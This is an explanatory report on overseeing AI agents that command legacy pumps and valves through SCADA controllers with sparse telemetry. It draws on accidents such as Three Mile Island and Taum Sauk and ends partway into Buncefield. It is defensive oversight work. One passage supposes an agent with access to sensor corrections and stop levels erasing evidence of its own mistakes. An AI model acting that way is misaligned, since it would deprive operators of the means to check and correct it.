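# Overseeing AI agents that act through legacy industrial equipment with little telemetry

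## What an old controller does and does not report

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. In industry, those actions can be commands to start a pump, open a valve or trip a breaker. Anyone overseeing such an agent has to be able to find out what its commands did, and to stop the agent. Finding out is already hard in much of industry. Engineers call the computers that act on physical equipment operational technology, or OT, and much of it is old. A legacy controller is an old industrial controller still in service that offers few status signals, keeps little or no log and does not check who sends it a command. It will switch a pump on when the right message arrives, but sometimes a person has to drive to the site to find out whether the pump turned.

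This problem is much older than AI. Operators have been able to tolerate it largely because people were sending the commands, which changes when an agent sends them instead.

### One command, from agent to pump

Suppose a water utility has a tank on a hill and an unattended pumping station a few miles below it. The tank is getting low, and an agent running on a server in the utility's offices decides to start pump 2.

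The agent's command to the pump goes first to the SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, which operators use to view and command many controllers from one place. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes the usual layout, in which a control server in a control centre connects to multiple field sites by radio, telephone, cable or satellite. The control server turns a command such as "start pump 2" into a short message and sends it over that link.

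At the station, the message reaches a programmable logic controller (PLC) or a remote terminal unit (RTU). Both are small computers that switch pumps, valves and breakers, and they do much the same job in a SCADA system. The message writes a value to a register, a numbered slot in the controller's memory that holds one number. For example, register 12 might hold the run command for pump 2, with 1 for on and 0 for off. The register stores no name or unit. A separate drawing or spreadsheet, which may be out of date, shows that register 12 controls pump 2 or that a 37 in register 40 means 3.7 metres of water.

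The PLC runs its program in a loop, typically many times a second, reading the inputs, working through the logic and setting the outputs. On its next pass it reads the 1 and puts a voltage on an output terminal. The voltage closes a relay, an electrically operated switch, and the relay closes the contactor, a heavier switch that can carry the motor's current. The motor turns the pump, and if the valves are open and the pump has water in it, water goes up the hill. A blown fuse, burnt-out coil, tripped overload or sheared coupling can break this chain, but register 12 still holds a 1 in every case.

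Engineers commonly sort the parts of such a chain into the layers of the Purdue model. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cyber security agencies, still use it as the framework for their joint guidance on AI in operational technology.

| Level | What sits there | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Relay, motor, pump, level sensor |
| 1 | Local controllers | The station's PLC |
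| 2 | Local supervision | SCADA server, operator's screen |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision | Database of past readings |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | The agent |

The same guidance places predictive models mostly at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data that the plant has exported. An agent's command to start a pump must therefore pass from the top levels of this table to the bottom, and any evidence of what happened must return through the same levels.

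### What comes back

Telemetry is the measurements and status signals that equipment sends to the people or systems supervising it. Most of it is sent only when the control server polls the equipment, requesting the contents of certain registers from each station in turn. NIST gives 5 seconds and 60 seconds as example polling intervals. Field sites may also have an alarm system that can send an alert between polls, but only for the conditions it was wired to detect.

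The interval is long because the links are slow and stations often share one. Suppose forty stations share a radio channel that carries 1,200 bits a second. A request of 8 bytes and a reply of 25, at ten bits to the byte, take a bit under 0.3 seconds. With time for the radios to switch between sending and receiving, each station takes about half a second, so a round of all forty takes about 20 seconds. Asking every station for another twenty registers, at two bytes each, adds about 13 seconds to the round. Engineers setting up such systems therefore had good reason to request as few registers as possible, and the ones they left out are often diagnostic.

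The operator's screen shows the result of the last poll. The historian, the plant's database of past readings, stores only what the polls collected, and many historians discard a reading that barely differs from the one before. If polls are 60 seconds apart, a pump that starts, trips on overload after four seconds and stays off may leave no sign that it ran.

### Four questions about a command

After any command, an overseer might want to know whether the controller received it, whether the equipment carried it out, who sent it, and why. Modern equipment on a good network can be set up to report most of this. A legacy controller may report none of it, and the gaps have different causes that need different remedies.

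Whether a command arrived is usually the smallest gap in what an old controller reports, because many industrial protocols answer a command with a short acknowledgement. On a noisy radio link, though, the acknowledgement can be lost as easily as the command, and the control centre can't tell which was lost. Resending "pump 2 on" does no harm, but resending "raise the gate one step" may, because the gate could move twice. Some protocols also let the server address every station at once, and stations don't reply to those messages.

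A PLC can report whether equipment obeyed a command only if it has been wired to detect this. An acknowledgement confirms the message, and a readback (the controller's own report of a stored command or value) confirms what is in the register, but neither shows whether the pump is running. For the PLC to report that the contactor closed, somebody has to fit an extra contact to it, run a pair of wires back to the panel and find a free input terminal. This costs little for one pump but more for several hundred stations, and a designer who expected a technician to visit every week could reasonably leave it out. The screen may then show the pump in green based on the command alone. NIST distinguishes closed-loop control, where the output feeds back into the input, from open-loop control, where established settings determine the output and nothing corrects it. From the control room, a pump without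 feedback is open loop, whatever the display shows. Even with the extra contact, the PLC can't confirm that the pump is turning, because a closed contactor shows only that the motor has power, which it also has when the coupling has sheared.

A register does not show who wrote to it. Engineers designed the older protocols for isolated networks, where they treated a physical connection to the control system as sufficient proof of identity, and the PLC carries out any well-formed message. CISA wrote in February 2026, as MeriTalk reported, that many operators still run protocols without basic authentication or integrity checks, so an intruder can impersonate a device or alter a message in transit. Even a genuine network address may not identify the sender. If three operators, a scheduling program and an agent all work through one SCADA server, the PLC receives all five senders' commands from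 the same address. These networks are also becoming less isolated. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026), testimony to Congress from the US government's audit office, describes increasing connections between internet-enabled devices and the technology that controls pumps and valves in the water sector.

A typical message has no field for the reason behind a command, and the controller has little room to store one. NIST notes that legacy systems often lack error logging and may not have the computing resources to add it. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) describes logging in OT as often minimal. The reasons stayed in shift logs or in people's memories. Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, reports on a survey of 696 practitioners by SANS, a cyber security training and research organisation. In it, 68% said that losing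 one or two veteran employees would delay their response to an incident or create severe operational risk, and only 5% reported no reliance on such employees. The survey asked about incidents, not the reasons for old commands, but presumably the same few people remember both.

### Why the equipment stays

Office computers last three to five years. NIST puts the life of operational technology (OT) at 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer, and CISA puts it at decades. *New Software. Old Hardware. Emerging Problems* (McNamara, 2026) describes modern software running inside systems that companies deployed 30 years ago.

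Owners keep old controllers only partly to save money. Many of these processes run continuously, and the owner has to plan an outage days or weeks ahead. A replacement needs exhaustive testing before it is installed, because its first fault may cause physical damage. Often only one vendor can service the system, and the owner can lose that vendor's support by installing another company's software without its approval. Meanwhile, the old controller still switches the pump every time, and nobody's budget accounts for what it fails to report.

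The slow adoption of secure industrial protocols shows how strong these pressures are. CISA says that secure versions have existed for more than two decades and that most of the industry has still not adopted them. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* describes cost as driving the choice between replacing components and keeping the old protocol but sending its traffic through a gateway that authenticates messages between parts of the network. The gateway is cheaper but protects nothing beyond it, so in the pumping station the last stretch, from gateway to PLC, would typically remain unchanged.

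In the 2026 SANS survey, 13% of respondents claimed full visibility of their office and plant networks (Muncaster, 2026, *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*). A year earlier, the SANS figure for industrial control systems was 12.6%, with the largest gaps near controllers and process-level equipment such as the pump. "Full visibility" in these surveys means being able to see an intruder at each stage of an attack, so the figures are an indirect guide to telemetry. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products for such networks and has an interest in the answer, surveyed more than 1,600 security and operations leaders (Pogorelec, 2026, *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment*). Legacy equipment was the most common visibility problem, named by 52% of respondents and by 49% of those who said they could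 see everything on their networks. Evidently, operators can have a machine on their inventory without getting information out of it. None of these figures shows how many pumps and breakers report their own state, which would be more useful to know.

### What changes when an agent sends the commands

The usual senders each make up for some of what the controller leaves out.

A fixed program sends the same few commands under the same conditions. If its rule is "start pump 2 when the tank falls below two metres", an engineer can later use the rule and the tank level to work out what started the pump and why, even without a log. A trained operator is far less predictable, but sends few commands, remembers that pump 2 sticks in cold weather, and calls the technician when the tank is slow to fill.

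Much of this compensation is lost with an agent, because its commands vary. *Agentic Industrial AI* (2026), a magazine issue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, notes that agents built on language models are not confined to predefined scripts. CISA and ASD's ACSC add that developers usually build some randomness into such models, so the same input can produce different outputs. Reading the agent's code therefore does not reveal which commands it sent on a particular day, or why.

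An agent can also send commands faster than evidence of their effects comes back. It is slower than a PLC, and the joint guidance warns that AI systems may miss the strict timing some equipment requires, but it is faster than a person. An agent that acts every five seconds on a station polled every 60 seconds can send a dozen commands based on one stale reading. The guidance advises caution with AI that directly influences control because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

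Fraunhofer IOSB describes a failure in which an agent searches technical documents, retrieves the wrong passages and produces a plausible but incorrect answer. Registers without units make this kind of mistake easy. Suppose an agent means to run a pump at 45 hertz and writes 45 to a speed register that counts in tenths of a hertz. The PLC accepts 45 because it is a legal value, and the readback matches the command, but the pump turns at 4.5 hertz and probably lifts no water. This error is harder to notice than an operator typing 45000 instead of 450, because 45 looks like a reasonable speed.

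An agent's most obvious limitation is that it knows the plant only through data. It doesn't hear a bearing or notice a wet floor. Krans and Idzikowski (2026), two engineers at a company that builds control systems, argue in *Agentic AI in OT* that people miss a lot too, and their argument deserves some weight. In their example, a change to a welder puts electrical noise on a line and occasionally makes a separate machine fault. The evidence is in the data from the start, but an operator may take a long time to connect the faults to the welder. An agent might do so sooner. But they say it would need continuous data from across the plant and a long, well-kept history to learn from, and a station that returns a few registers a minute supplies neither.

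Most agents in industry do not yet face this test because they only advise. Krans and Idzikowski wrote in July 2026 that typical deployments monitor equipment, flag anomalies and leave the decision to an operator, and that full autonomy is a longer-term prospect. Among Fraunhofer IOSB's projects, the assistant for an injection moulding machine has read-only access, and the agent for power-grid control rooms proposes solutions but does not intervene. An assistant on a test plant with tanks, a pump and a valve does carry out simple control tasks. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, only 19% of respondents were using AI of any kind in four or more operational areas.

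Krans and Idzikowski also report that engineers and operators on the plant floor are trying out AI tools on their own, outside official deployments, often without clear rules from their employers on how those tools may interact with critical systems.

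## Listing what can be observed before an agent is connected

Before anyone connects an agent to a plant, the operator needs to know what evidence each of the agent's commands would leave. The usual first step is an asset inventory, a regularly updated list of the plant's systems, hardware and software. The main official guidance on making one is CISA's *Foundations for OT Cybersecurity* (2025), which agencies from five other countries helped to publish. CISA advises owners to set the scope, identify the assets, record each asset's attributes, sort the assets into a taxonomy and keep the data current for as long as the equipment is in service.

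This list is hard to compile on old networks. In an office, a scanning program can query every address and list the devices that respond. CISA warns in its zero trust guidance that ordinary scanning may knock a legacy device offline, so people surveying industrial networks mostly monitor existing traffic instead. This misses any device that doesn't transmit. Automated tools may also produce only partial results where a network has isolated parts, and they have difficulty reading some vendors' proprietary protocols. At a pumping station with one PLC on a radio link, somebody will probably have to open the cabinet to see what is installed.

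The finished inventory lists devices, but it does not show whether anyone would notice if pump 2 ignored an order. Overseeing an agent takes another list, with one row for each command the agent could send. The row records:

- the readback;
- any feedback signal from the equipment itself, such as an extra contact on the pump's contactor;
- any independent measurement, meaning a reading of the physical process that does not pass through the controller being checked;
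- the delay before each of these arrives;
- what would go unnoticed if all of them were wrong.

To fill in the last entry, the surveyor must assume that every reading is false and work out what would happen to the plant and who would find out first. For a remote tank, the first person to notice might be a neighbour whose garden is wet.

### A tank with its pump stuck on

Suppose the tank on the hill has a floor area of 100 square metres. The water is 3.0 metres deep, and the tank overflows at 5.0 metres. The pump delivers 200 cubic metres an hour, and customers draw between 0 and 100. A sensor at the tank has its own radio, so its readings do not pass through the station's PLC. The control server polls the sensor every 15 minutes.

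The agent decides that the tank holds enough and orders the pump off. The PLC accepts the command, stores a 0 in register 12 and removes the voltage from its output. But the relay's contacts have welded together, which can happen when they carry too much current, so the contactor stays closed and the pump keeps running. The readback is still 0, and the operator's screen shows a stopped pump.

The tank has room for another 2.0 metres of water over an area of 100 square metres, or 200 cubic metres. With no demand, the full inflow of 200 cubic metres an hour stays in the tank, which overflows in 60 minutes. At full demand, only 100 cubic metres an hour stay, and the tank overflows in 120 minutes. The process safety time is the time between a failure and the harm it causes if no person or device intervenes. Demand over the next hour is uncertain, so the safe figure to plan on is 60 minutes.

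With no demand, the water rises half a metre between polls. If the last poll came just before the command, the next three readings are 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5 metres, and the fourth comes as the tank overflows. An overseer has three chances to notice before then, or two if the radio link drops a message.

A survey of this station might begin as follows, with the longest normal delay beside each signal.

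| Command | Readback | Feedback signal | Independent measurement | Unnoticed if all are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the pump | Run register, seconds | None | Tank level, 15 min | Overflow in 60 to 120 min |
| Start the pump | Run register, seconds | None | Tank level, 15 min | Empty tank, in 3 hours at full demand |
| Set the pump's speed | Speed register, seconds | None | Tank level, 30 min (two readings) | Pump turns too slowly to lift water |
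| Reset the motor's overload trip | Reset register, seconds | None | None | Overheated motor restarts and burns out |

Everything the operator knows about the pump itself comes from one level sensor. The station looks better supervised than it is because every row of the table lists a quick readback. Extra sensors can fill some of the gaps, but the survey has to come first to show where they are needed.

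### Three accidents in which the display was wrong

Operators have relied on incomplete or false readings in some of the best-documented industrial accidents. Human operators ran the plants in all three accidents below, and each plant had far more instruments than the pumping station.

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shut down automatically after its feedwater pumps stopped. A relief valve had opened to lower the pressure in the cooling system. It should have closed 13 seconds into the event but stuck open, and a light in the control room led the operators to believe it had closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. Cooling water escaped through the valve for two hours and 22 minutes. Another instrument misled the operators into thinking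 the system was too full, so they cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods and severely damaged.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island noted that the light was added after the same valve had stuck open a year before the accident. The plant's owners had found a gap in what operators could see, and they filled it with a light that showed the command sent to the valve. In a survey, the light would be listed under readback, and the feedback column would still be empty.

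The operators had independent evidence that the valve was open, because hot water escaping through it heats the pipe below. An emergency procedure treated 200°F in that pipe as a sign of an open valve, and the recorded temperature reached 285°F. But the operators testified that the pipe normally ran hot because a valve leaked slightly, and they attributed the high reading to leftover heat. A survey that listed only the pipe temperature as a check would not have helped them much. It would also have needed to list the pipe's usual temperature, and someone would have had to object that a reading that always looks slightly abnormal is a poor check on the valve.

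On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower whose level sensor covered a five-foot span within the bottom nine feet. The liquid rose above the sensor's range while the displayed level stayed plausible. *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), by the CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, compares the displayed level with the level investigators later calculated.

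| Time | Displayed level | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| Before 5:00 a.m. | 99% (8.95 ft) | 13.3 ft |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% (8.65 ft) | 67 ft |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% (8.4 ft) | 98 ft |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% (8.0 ft) | 140 ft |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% (7.9 ft) | 158 ft |

For about three hours the crew pumped liquid into the tower while little or none flowed out. The operator at the control board saw the displayed level fall and thought this was normal, because in past startups the level had dropped as the tower heated up. At 1:14 p.m. liquid spilled over the top of the tower into the pipework and escaped through a vent stack. The display had been wrong for more than eight hours when the vapour exploded at 1:20, killing 15 workers and injuring at least 170 other people.

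Nearly everything operators could have used to check the display was also out of order. A separate high-level switch never sounded. The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been too dirty to read for several years. A flow meter showed about 4,100 barrels a day leaving the tower when the outlet valve was shut and there was probably no flow. One alarm did sound at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on until the explosion, but operators routinely filled the tower past the alarm level during startups, so the alarm was not unusual to them. A surveyor who left the last column of the table blank because so many instruments seemed unlikely to fail together would have been wrong about this tower.

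The third accident most resembles the tank. The upper reservoir at Taum Sauk, Missouri, had no spillway. The power company AmerenUE filled it by pumping, so to prevent an overflow it had to measure the level and stop the pumps in time. At 5:15 a.m. on 14 December 2005, the display showed the water at an elevation of 1,593.7 feet, and an operator stopped the last pump just short of its automatic cut-off at 1,594. FERC's *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006), from the US energy regulator's staff, puts the true level at about 1,597.7 feet. The lowest part of the wall was at 1,597.0 feet, so water poured over it and washed out the rock bank beneath. The whole reservoir, more than five million cubic metres, emptied in about 25 minutes, and the flood destroyed the home of a state park's superintendent.

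*Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006) traces the false reading to how AmerenUE had mounted its sensors. The three engineers, an independent panel appointed by the regulator, found that the sensors hung in plastic pipes down the reservoir's sloping inner face. AmerenUE had not anchored the pipes because it did not want bolt holes in a new waterproof liner. The pumped water pushed the pipes sideways, which pulled the sensors up. A raised pressure sensor has less water above it, so it reports a water level that is too low.

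The company knew about part of this. On 27 September its staff saw water within four inches of the top of the wall while the display showed a lower level, and they added 0.4 feet to the reading. In early October they found the pipes bowed and lowered the pumps' stop levels by two feet, in the words of an internal message "so that we won't pump over the reservoir walls". They planned the repair for the spring. But the pipes were still moving, so a fixed correction could not keep the reading accurate. The last large shift probably came about six hours before the breach, at about 11:20 p.m. on 13 December, when both pumps were running and the displayed level did not change for 12 minutes. By then the readings had been wrong for at least 11 weeks, though the size of the error varied.

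### How a survey goes wrong

A survey compiled from Taum Sauk's documents would have looked reassuring. Besides the pressure sensors, the reservoir had two probes near the top of the wall that were meant to stop the pumps if water touched them. The records disagree about where they were:

| Source | Lower probe (ft) | Upper probe (ft) |
|---|---|---|
| Comments in the PLC program | 1,596.5 | 1,596.7 |
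| Electrical drawing, December 2004 | 1,596.7 | 1,596.9 |
| As found after the breach | 1,597.4 | 1,597.7 |

Both sets of documents put the probes just below the lowest part of the wall, but they actually hung above it, so water would run over the wall before it touched either one. Hendron and colleagues found no record of why or when anyone had raised them. A company executive doubted that they had ever been at the heights on the drawing, because each cable had only two tape marks, one for the probe's original height and one for the height at which investigators found it. The wall originally stood at 1,599 feet all the way round, but settlement had since lowered it by one to two feet. A surveyor who relied on the original design would therefore have had outdated heights for both the probes and the wall.

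Bypasses are harder to find than old drawings, because the people who make them often regard them as repairs. Operators tire of false alarms, and someone runs a wire around a sensor or edits a line of the program. At Taum Sauk, the probes had been stopping the pumps unnecessarily, apparently because of waves. The original program stopped the pumps if either probe got wet. After the change, both had to stay wet for 60 seconds. FERC found no document giving the technical reasons for the change. Its staff estimated that the water did reach the lower probe on the morning of the breach. Under the new logic, that alone could not stop the pumps, and nobody would have known about it, because the lower probe neither raised an alarm nor left an entry in the historian. The staff calculated that if either probe had been enough to stop the pumps after a ten-second delay, they would have stopped early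 enough to keep at least 3.6 inches of water from going over the wall. That might not have saved the dam, since the water was already above its lowest point.

Sometimes a signal exists but nothing uses it. At Taum Sauk, the program for one of the two pumps referred to the probes' signal by a name with two letters missing, so the probes could never have stopped that pump. The other pump's program had the right name. The error did not matter on the day because the affected pump had already stopped. It is still a good reason not to copy one station's survey to a supposedly identical neighbour, though that would be tempting with several hundred stations to survey.

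The plant also had a pressure gauge on the pipe that carried water between the reservoir and the turbines. It was less accurate than the reservoir's own sensors and was reliable only when the pumps and turbines were stopped. But at 5:50 a.m. on 13 December, almost a day before the breach, the level measured by the gauge was 4.2 feet higher than the level on the display. Hendron and colleagues compared the two readings afterwards using stored data, which the control system had not done at the time.

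An agent has only the data it receives, so it can't read a dial on the pump's casing or a lamp inside the cabinet, though a visiting technician can. At Three Mile Island, some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The survey should therefore record where each signal appears and whether the agent, the remote operator or only a visitor can read it.

Signed forms are weak evidence too. At Texas City a supervisor told technicians to stop checking the critical alarms because the unit was starting up, then initialled the startup procedure to confirm that the checks were finished. Producing the condition and watching for the signal is more reliable. For the tank, a technician could watch the pump while the control room sends each command, and measure the water level with a tape to compare it with the reported level. These checks would catch a wrong drawing, a dead input or a misread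 unit of measurement, but they wouldn't show that the relay will open next month.

Tests also go out of date. When AmerenUE commissioned the probes in the autumn of 2004, its staff lowered them into the reservoir and confirmed that the stop signal reached the plant. By the end of the year, somebody had changed the program. FERC found no formal process for controlling or testing such changes. Whoever made a change decided how much to test it. CISA advises putting every change through a review covering engineering, safety, operations and maintenance, with written authorisation and a full backup immediately before and after the change. This review is a sensible time to repeat the affected rows of the survey. Each row needs a date so that a reader can see whether the last test came before or after the last change.

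### Commands the survey should rule out

Some commands should be off limits to an agent as soon as the survey is done. The clearest cases are commands that can do harm and leave no evidence beyond a readback, such as the overload trip reset in the table. The overload trips when the motor draws too much current, and neither the register nor the tank level would show whether the motor had cooled. A person can go and find out why it tripped.

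Late evidence can be as bad as none, so the delay plus the time somebody needs to act must be shorter than the process safety time. Suppose the tank overflows 60 minutes after a failed stop, and a technician takes 40 minutes to reach the pumping station and switch the pump off by hand. If the first level reading after the failed stop arrives at 15 minutes and someone acts on it immediately, the pump stops at 55 minutes, five minutes before the overflow. If the radio link drops that reading, the next one arrives at 30 minutes and the pump stops at 70, ten minutes too late.

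The agent should not be allowed to start the pump if nobody could tell, in time to act, that it had failed to stop. Forbidding the agent to stop the pump would make little sense, since a running pump has to stop sometime. The same applies to opening a valve that may not close, or to any other command that someone will later need to reverse.

An agent also shouldn't be able to change the instruments and protections that people use to check on it, including sensor corrections, alarm limits, automatic stop levels and the PLC's program. AmerenUE's staff altered all of these except, as far as investigators found, the alarm limits. They had understandable reasons, but their changes left the reservoir's display and backup both wrong. An agent with the same access could make a mistake and then remove the evidence of it while trying to correct an odd reading.

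The list should also include commands that push the process beyond the range of its sensors. The Texas City crew deliberately filled the tower until the sensor read 99%, and above that point the display could not show whether the tower held ten feet of liquid or a hundred. If the tank's sensor stopped reading at 4.5 metres, the agent should not fill the tank to 4.4 metres.

The list must be updated whenever the equipment changes. CSB concluded early in its investigation that BP should not have started the tower, because its level indicator, its level alarm and a control valve had known faults. Supervisors knew that the level sensor needed repair but had postponed the work until after the startup. When a sensor fault is reported, the agent should lose every command that depends on that sensor, and the survey already shows which commands those are. If the tank's level sensor fails, the agent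 loses the start and speed commands but keeps the stop command, though someone would have to go to the station to see whether it had worked.

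## Adding measurements that do not depend on the controller

After the accident at Three Mile Island, other nuclear plants needed to know whether a relief valve was open without relying on the signal that had ordered it to close. A sensor clamped to the outside of the pipe can pick up the noise of steam rushing through an open valve. *Acoustic Monitoring of Relief Valve Position* (1980), from EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, reports tests on six types of valve. Sound levels were 100 to 1,000 times higher with a valve open than with it shut. In one test at a plant, the instruments immediately showed that a valve had not quite closed and was leaking. EPRI presented the results in August 1979, less than five months after the accident, and several utilities had installed monitors by the following February. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, also called for valve position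 indication in every plant's control room, according to its *Task II.D Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements*.

A brownfield retrofit adds sensors, links or protections to a working plant without replacing its control system. Before an agent starts sending commands at a pumping station, a retrofit can fill the gaps that the survey found.

### The available additions and how they fail

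For a pump, the cheapest useful addition is probably a motor-current clamp. This is a hinged ring that closes around one of the wires feeding the motor and measures the current from its magnetic field. Fitting it doesn't require cutting the wire, but an electrician will normally switch the panel off to work in it, so the pump stops for perhaps half an hour. The clamp shows whether the motor is drawing power, regardless of what the PLC's register holds. *Metering Best Practices Guide* (2015), from the US Department of Energy, describes current transformers, the sensors in many such clamps, as generally maintenance-free if they suit the conditions.

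A clamp can still give a misleading reading. A motor with a sheared coupling keeps turning and may draw a third of its full current, so a sensor set to report "running" at any current above zero would miss the fault. If the installer closes the clamp around all three supply wires instead of one, the magnetic fields cancel and the reading stays near zero. A dead sensor may also read zero, just as a working one would after a successful stop.

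Valves need a different sensor, such as a limit switch, which a moving part presses at the end of its travel. A pair of these switches shows whether a valve is fully open, fully shut or stuck in between. The valve is usually out of service during installation, because the fitter has to move it through its whole travel to set the switches. The switches can work loose later. They also tend to sense the stem rather than the disc inside the pipe, so they may still indicate "shut" when the disc has broken off. Nuclear Engineering International describes a more elaborate position sensor that the Pilgrim nuclear plant in Massachusetts retrofitted to an 18-inch check valve, a type that the flow opens and closes. The sensor stores each movement for comparison from year to year and has three adjustable limits that work as limit switches. It worked well enough for Pilgrim to plan the same retrofit on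 the system's other 18-inch check valve.

A clamp-on ultrasonic flow meter gives better evidence that water is moving than a normal motor current or an open valve does. Two sensors on the outside of the pipe send pulses of sound diagonally through the water, and the pulse travelling with the flow arrives slightly sooner than the one travelling against it. Plant Services' *How ultrasonic flow meter technology helps drive energy efficiency* notes that the installer doesn't have to cut the pipe or get a permit for welding. Fuji Electric, which sells these meters, adds in *Top Tips for Flow Meters* that nobody has to drain the pipe. The *Metering Best Practices Guide* says that these meters are expensive to buy but often much cheaper to install than ordinary meters, which can cost more to install than to buy if the system has to shut down.

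Bends and valves disturb the flow, so most flow meters of this kind need a straight run of pipe, which a cramped pumping station may not have. Doppler meters rely on echoes from bubbles or particles, so they fail in very clean liquids and are a poor choice for drinking water.

A station may already have a flow meter that sends a pulse each time a fixed number of gallons passes through it. The *Metering Best Practices Guide* says that a very large meter may send only one pulse per 1,000 gallons. The pump in the tank example delivers 200 cubic metres an hour, so those pulses would be about 68 seconds apart, and it would take longer than that to be sure that the flow had stopped.

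Battery-powered wireless sensors for temperature, vibration or pressure often attach with a magnet or strap while the plant is running. In the survey, the overload trip reset was the command with no independent measurement. A temperature sensor on the casing of pump 2's motor would give some evidence for it, though the casing's temperature lags behind that of the windings inside. Wireless sensors leave gaps in the data when their batteries run flat or radio interference blocks their messages. The *Metering Best Practices Guide* recommends alarms for these gaps. It also describes filling them with averages or interpolated values, which is reasonable for an energy study, but someone overseeing an agent needs to see the gaps because the filled-in values were not measured.

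A camera and software can convert the angle of a dial's needle into a number without anyone touching the equipment or shutting it down. The reading will include any error in the dial, and glare, dirt or a knocked bracket can add more. A camera on the sight glass at Texas City would not have given a usable reading, because the glass had been too dirty to read for years.

The existing instruments may also be able to provide more information. Daboul (2026), in *How Legacy Plants Can Connect AI to the Factory Floor*, argues that plants should start with the signals they have and add sensors only to fill clear gaps. Daboul, an engineer at an automation contractor, is writing about AI that observes and advises. An agent that sends commands will probably expose more gaps, but it still makes sense to start with the existing signals.

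Many instruments send their reading as an electric current, from 4 milliamps at the bottom of their range to 20 at the top. Suppose a level sensor with a range of 0 to 5 metres is wired to a PLC. At 3.0 metres it sends 4 + 16 × 3/5 = 13.6 milliamps. If someone has set the range in the PLC to 0 to 6 metres, the PLC converts this current to 3.6 metres, and every screen shows the wrong level. A signal isolator passes the current on to the PLC and produces an electrically separate copy, which another device can convert using the correct range. Fitting the isolator interrupts the signal for a few minutes, so operators have to run that part of the process by hand. If the isolator fails later, it may cut the signal again.

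The copied sensor signal would expose a wrong range, a frozen program or a correction typed into the PLC, but not a bad sensor. At Taum Sauk, it would have repeated the same falsely low water level. The 4-milliamp minimum helps identify dead sensors, because an empty tank still produces 4 milliamps, while a broken wire carries no current. A motor-current clamp with the same kind of output prevents most confusion between a dead sensor and a stopped pump.

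Some of these instruments also use HART (Highway Addressable Remote Transducer), a protocol that adds a digital signal to the same pair of wires. The signal can carry the instrument's own fault reports, a second measurement such as temperature, and a flag showing that someone has changed the settings. An old PLC typically reads only the current and ignores the digital signal. Beckhoff, an automation supplier, collects this data through the second channel of a signal isolator. PCNE's *Connectivity From the Field to the Cloud* describes a wireless adapter that fits onto existing HART instruments and sends the extra data alongside the measured value. The process need not stop for installation if an isolator or a convenient connection point is already there. But HART carries messages in both directions, so a device that reads an instrument might also change its settings unless the instrument's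 write protection is on.

A protocol converter translates an old controller's messages into a modern format. If the controller has a spare port, engineers can usually connect the converter while the process runs. NAMUR, ProcessNet, VDMA and ZVEI's *MTP and NOA* (2021), a status report from four German industry and engineering bodies, notes that such gateways can reach older devices only if the manufacturers disclose how the data is structured. Converters are easy to overrate because they can give an agent hundreds of new values, none of which is an independent measurement. The run register for pump 2, for example, is just as wrong after conversion. Some converters also keep repeating the last value after the link to the controller has failed.

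| Addition | New sensor? | Bypasses the PLC? | Typical interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor-current clamp | Yes | Yes | One motor, under an hour |
| Valve limit switches | Yes | If wired separately | One valve, hours |
| Clamp-on flow meter | Yes | Yes | None |
| Wireless sensor | Yes | Yes | Usually none |
| Camera on a dial | No | Yes | None |
| Copy of a 4–20 mA signal | No | Yes | One signal, minutes |
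| HART data | No | Yes | None, or one signal for minutes |
| Protocol converter | No | No | Usually none |

People can also provide an independent check. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training staff to compare an AI system's output with vibration, temperature or voltage readings and with what they can see, hear and feel.

### The tank with a current sensor

In the tank example, the tank would overflow 60 minutes after a failed stop, and the technician needs 40 minutes to get there. Somebody therefore has to notice the failure within 20 minutes. Polling the level every 15 minutes may give only one reading in that time.

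Suppose the utility adds a current sensor that reports every 10 seconds, or 120 times in 20 minutes. To avoid false alarms from a slow contactor, the utility sets the alarm to go off only after three readings in a row show the motor still running.

| After a failed stop | Level poll | Current sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 15 min | 30 s |
| Pump switched off by hand | 55 min | 40 min 30 s |
| Water depth at that point | 4.83 m | 4.35 m |
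| Time left before overflow | 5 min | 19 min 30 s |
| Pump off if one message is lost | 70 min, after overflow | 40 min 40 s at most |

The sensor needs its own link, such as a mobile-data modem, because it can't use the shared radio channel from the earlier example, where a round of forty stations took about 20 seconds. If the sensor and modem have no connection to the PLC, an intruder who gets into them can falsify the current reading but can't start a pump.

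The level sensor is still necessary, because a pump running against a closed valve draws current but lifts no water. After a start command, the current sensor gives early evidence that the command worked, and the level sensor confirms it later. The current reading also helps reveal the mistake of the agent that set the pump to 4.5 hertz instead of 45, since a pump turning that slowly draws far less power than usual.

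With both sensors working, the utility could reasonably let the agent start the pump, because noticing a failed stop in time would no longer depend on one radio message.

### Buncefield: a second sensor that did not work

At the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England, a pipeline began delivering petrol to Tank 912 on the evening of 10 December 2005. The tank had a gauge that showed the level in the control room, and a separate high-level switch to sound an alarm and close the pipeline valves if the petrol rose too high. The official account is *Buncefield*, published in 2011 by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulators of major-hazard sites.

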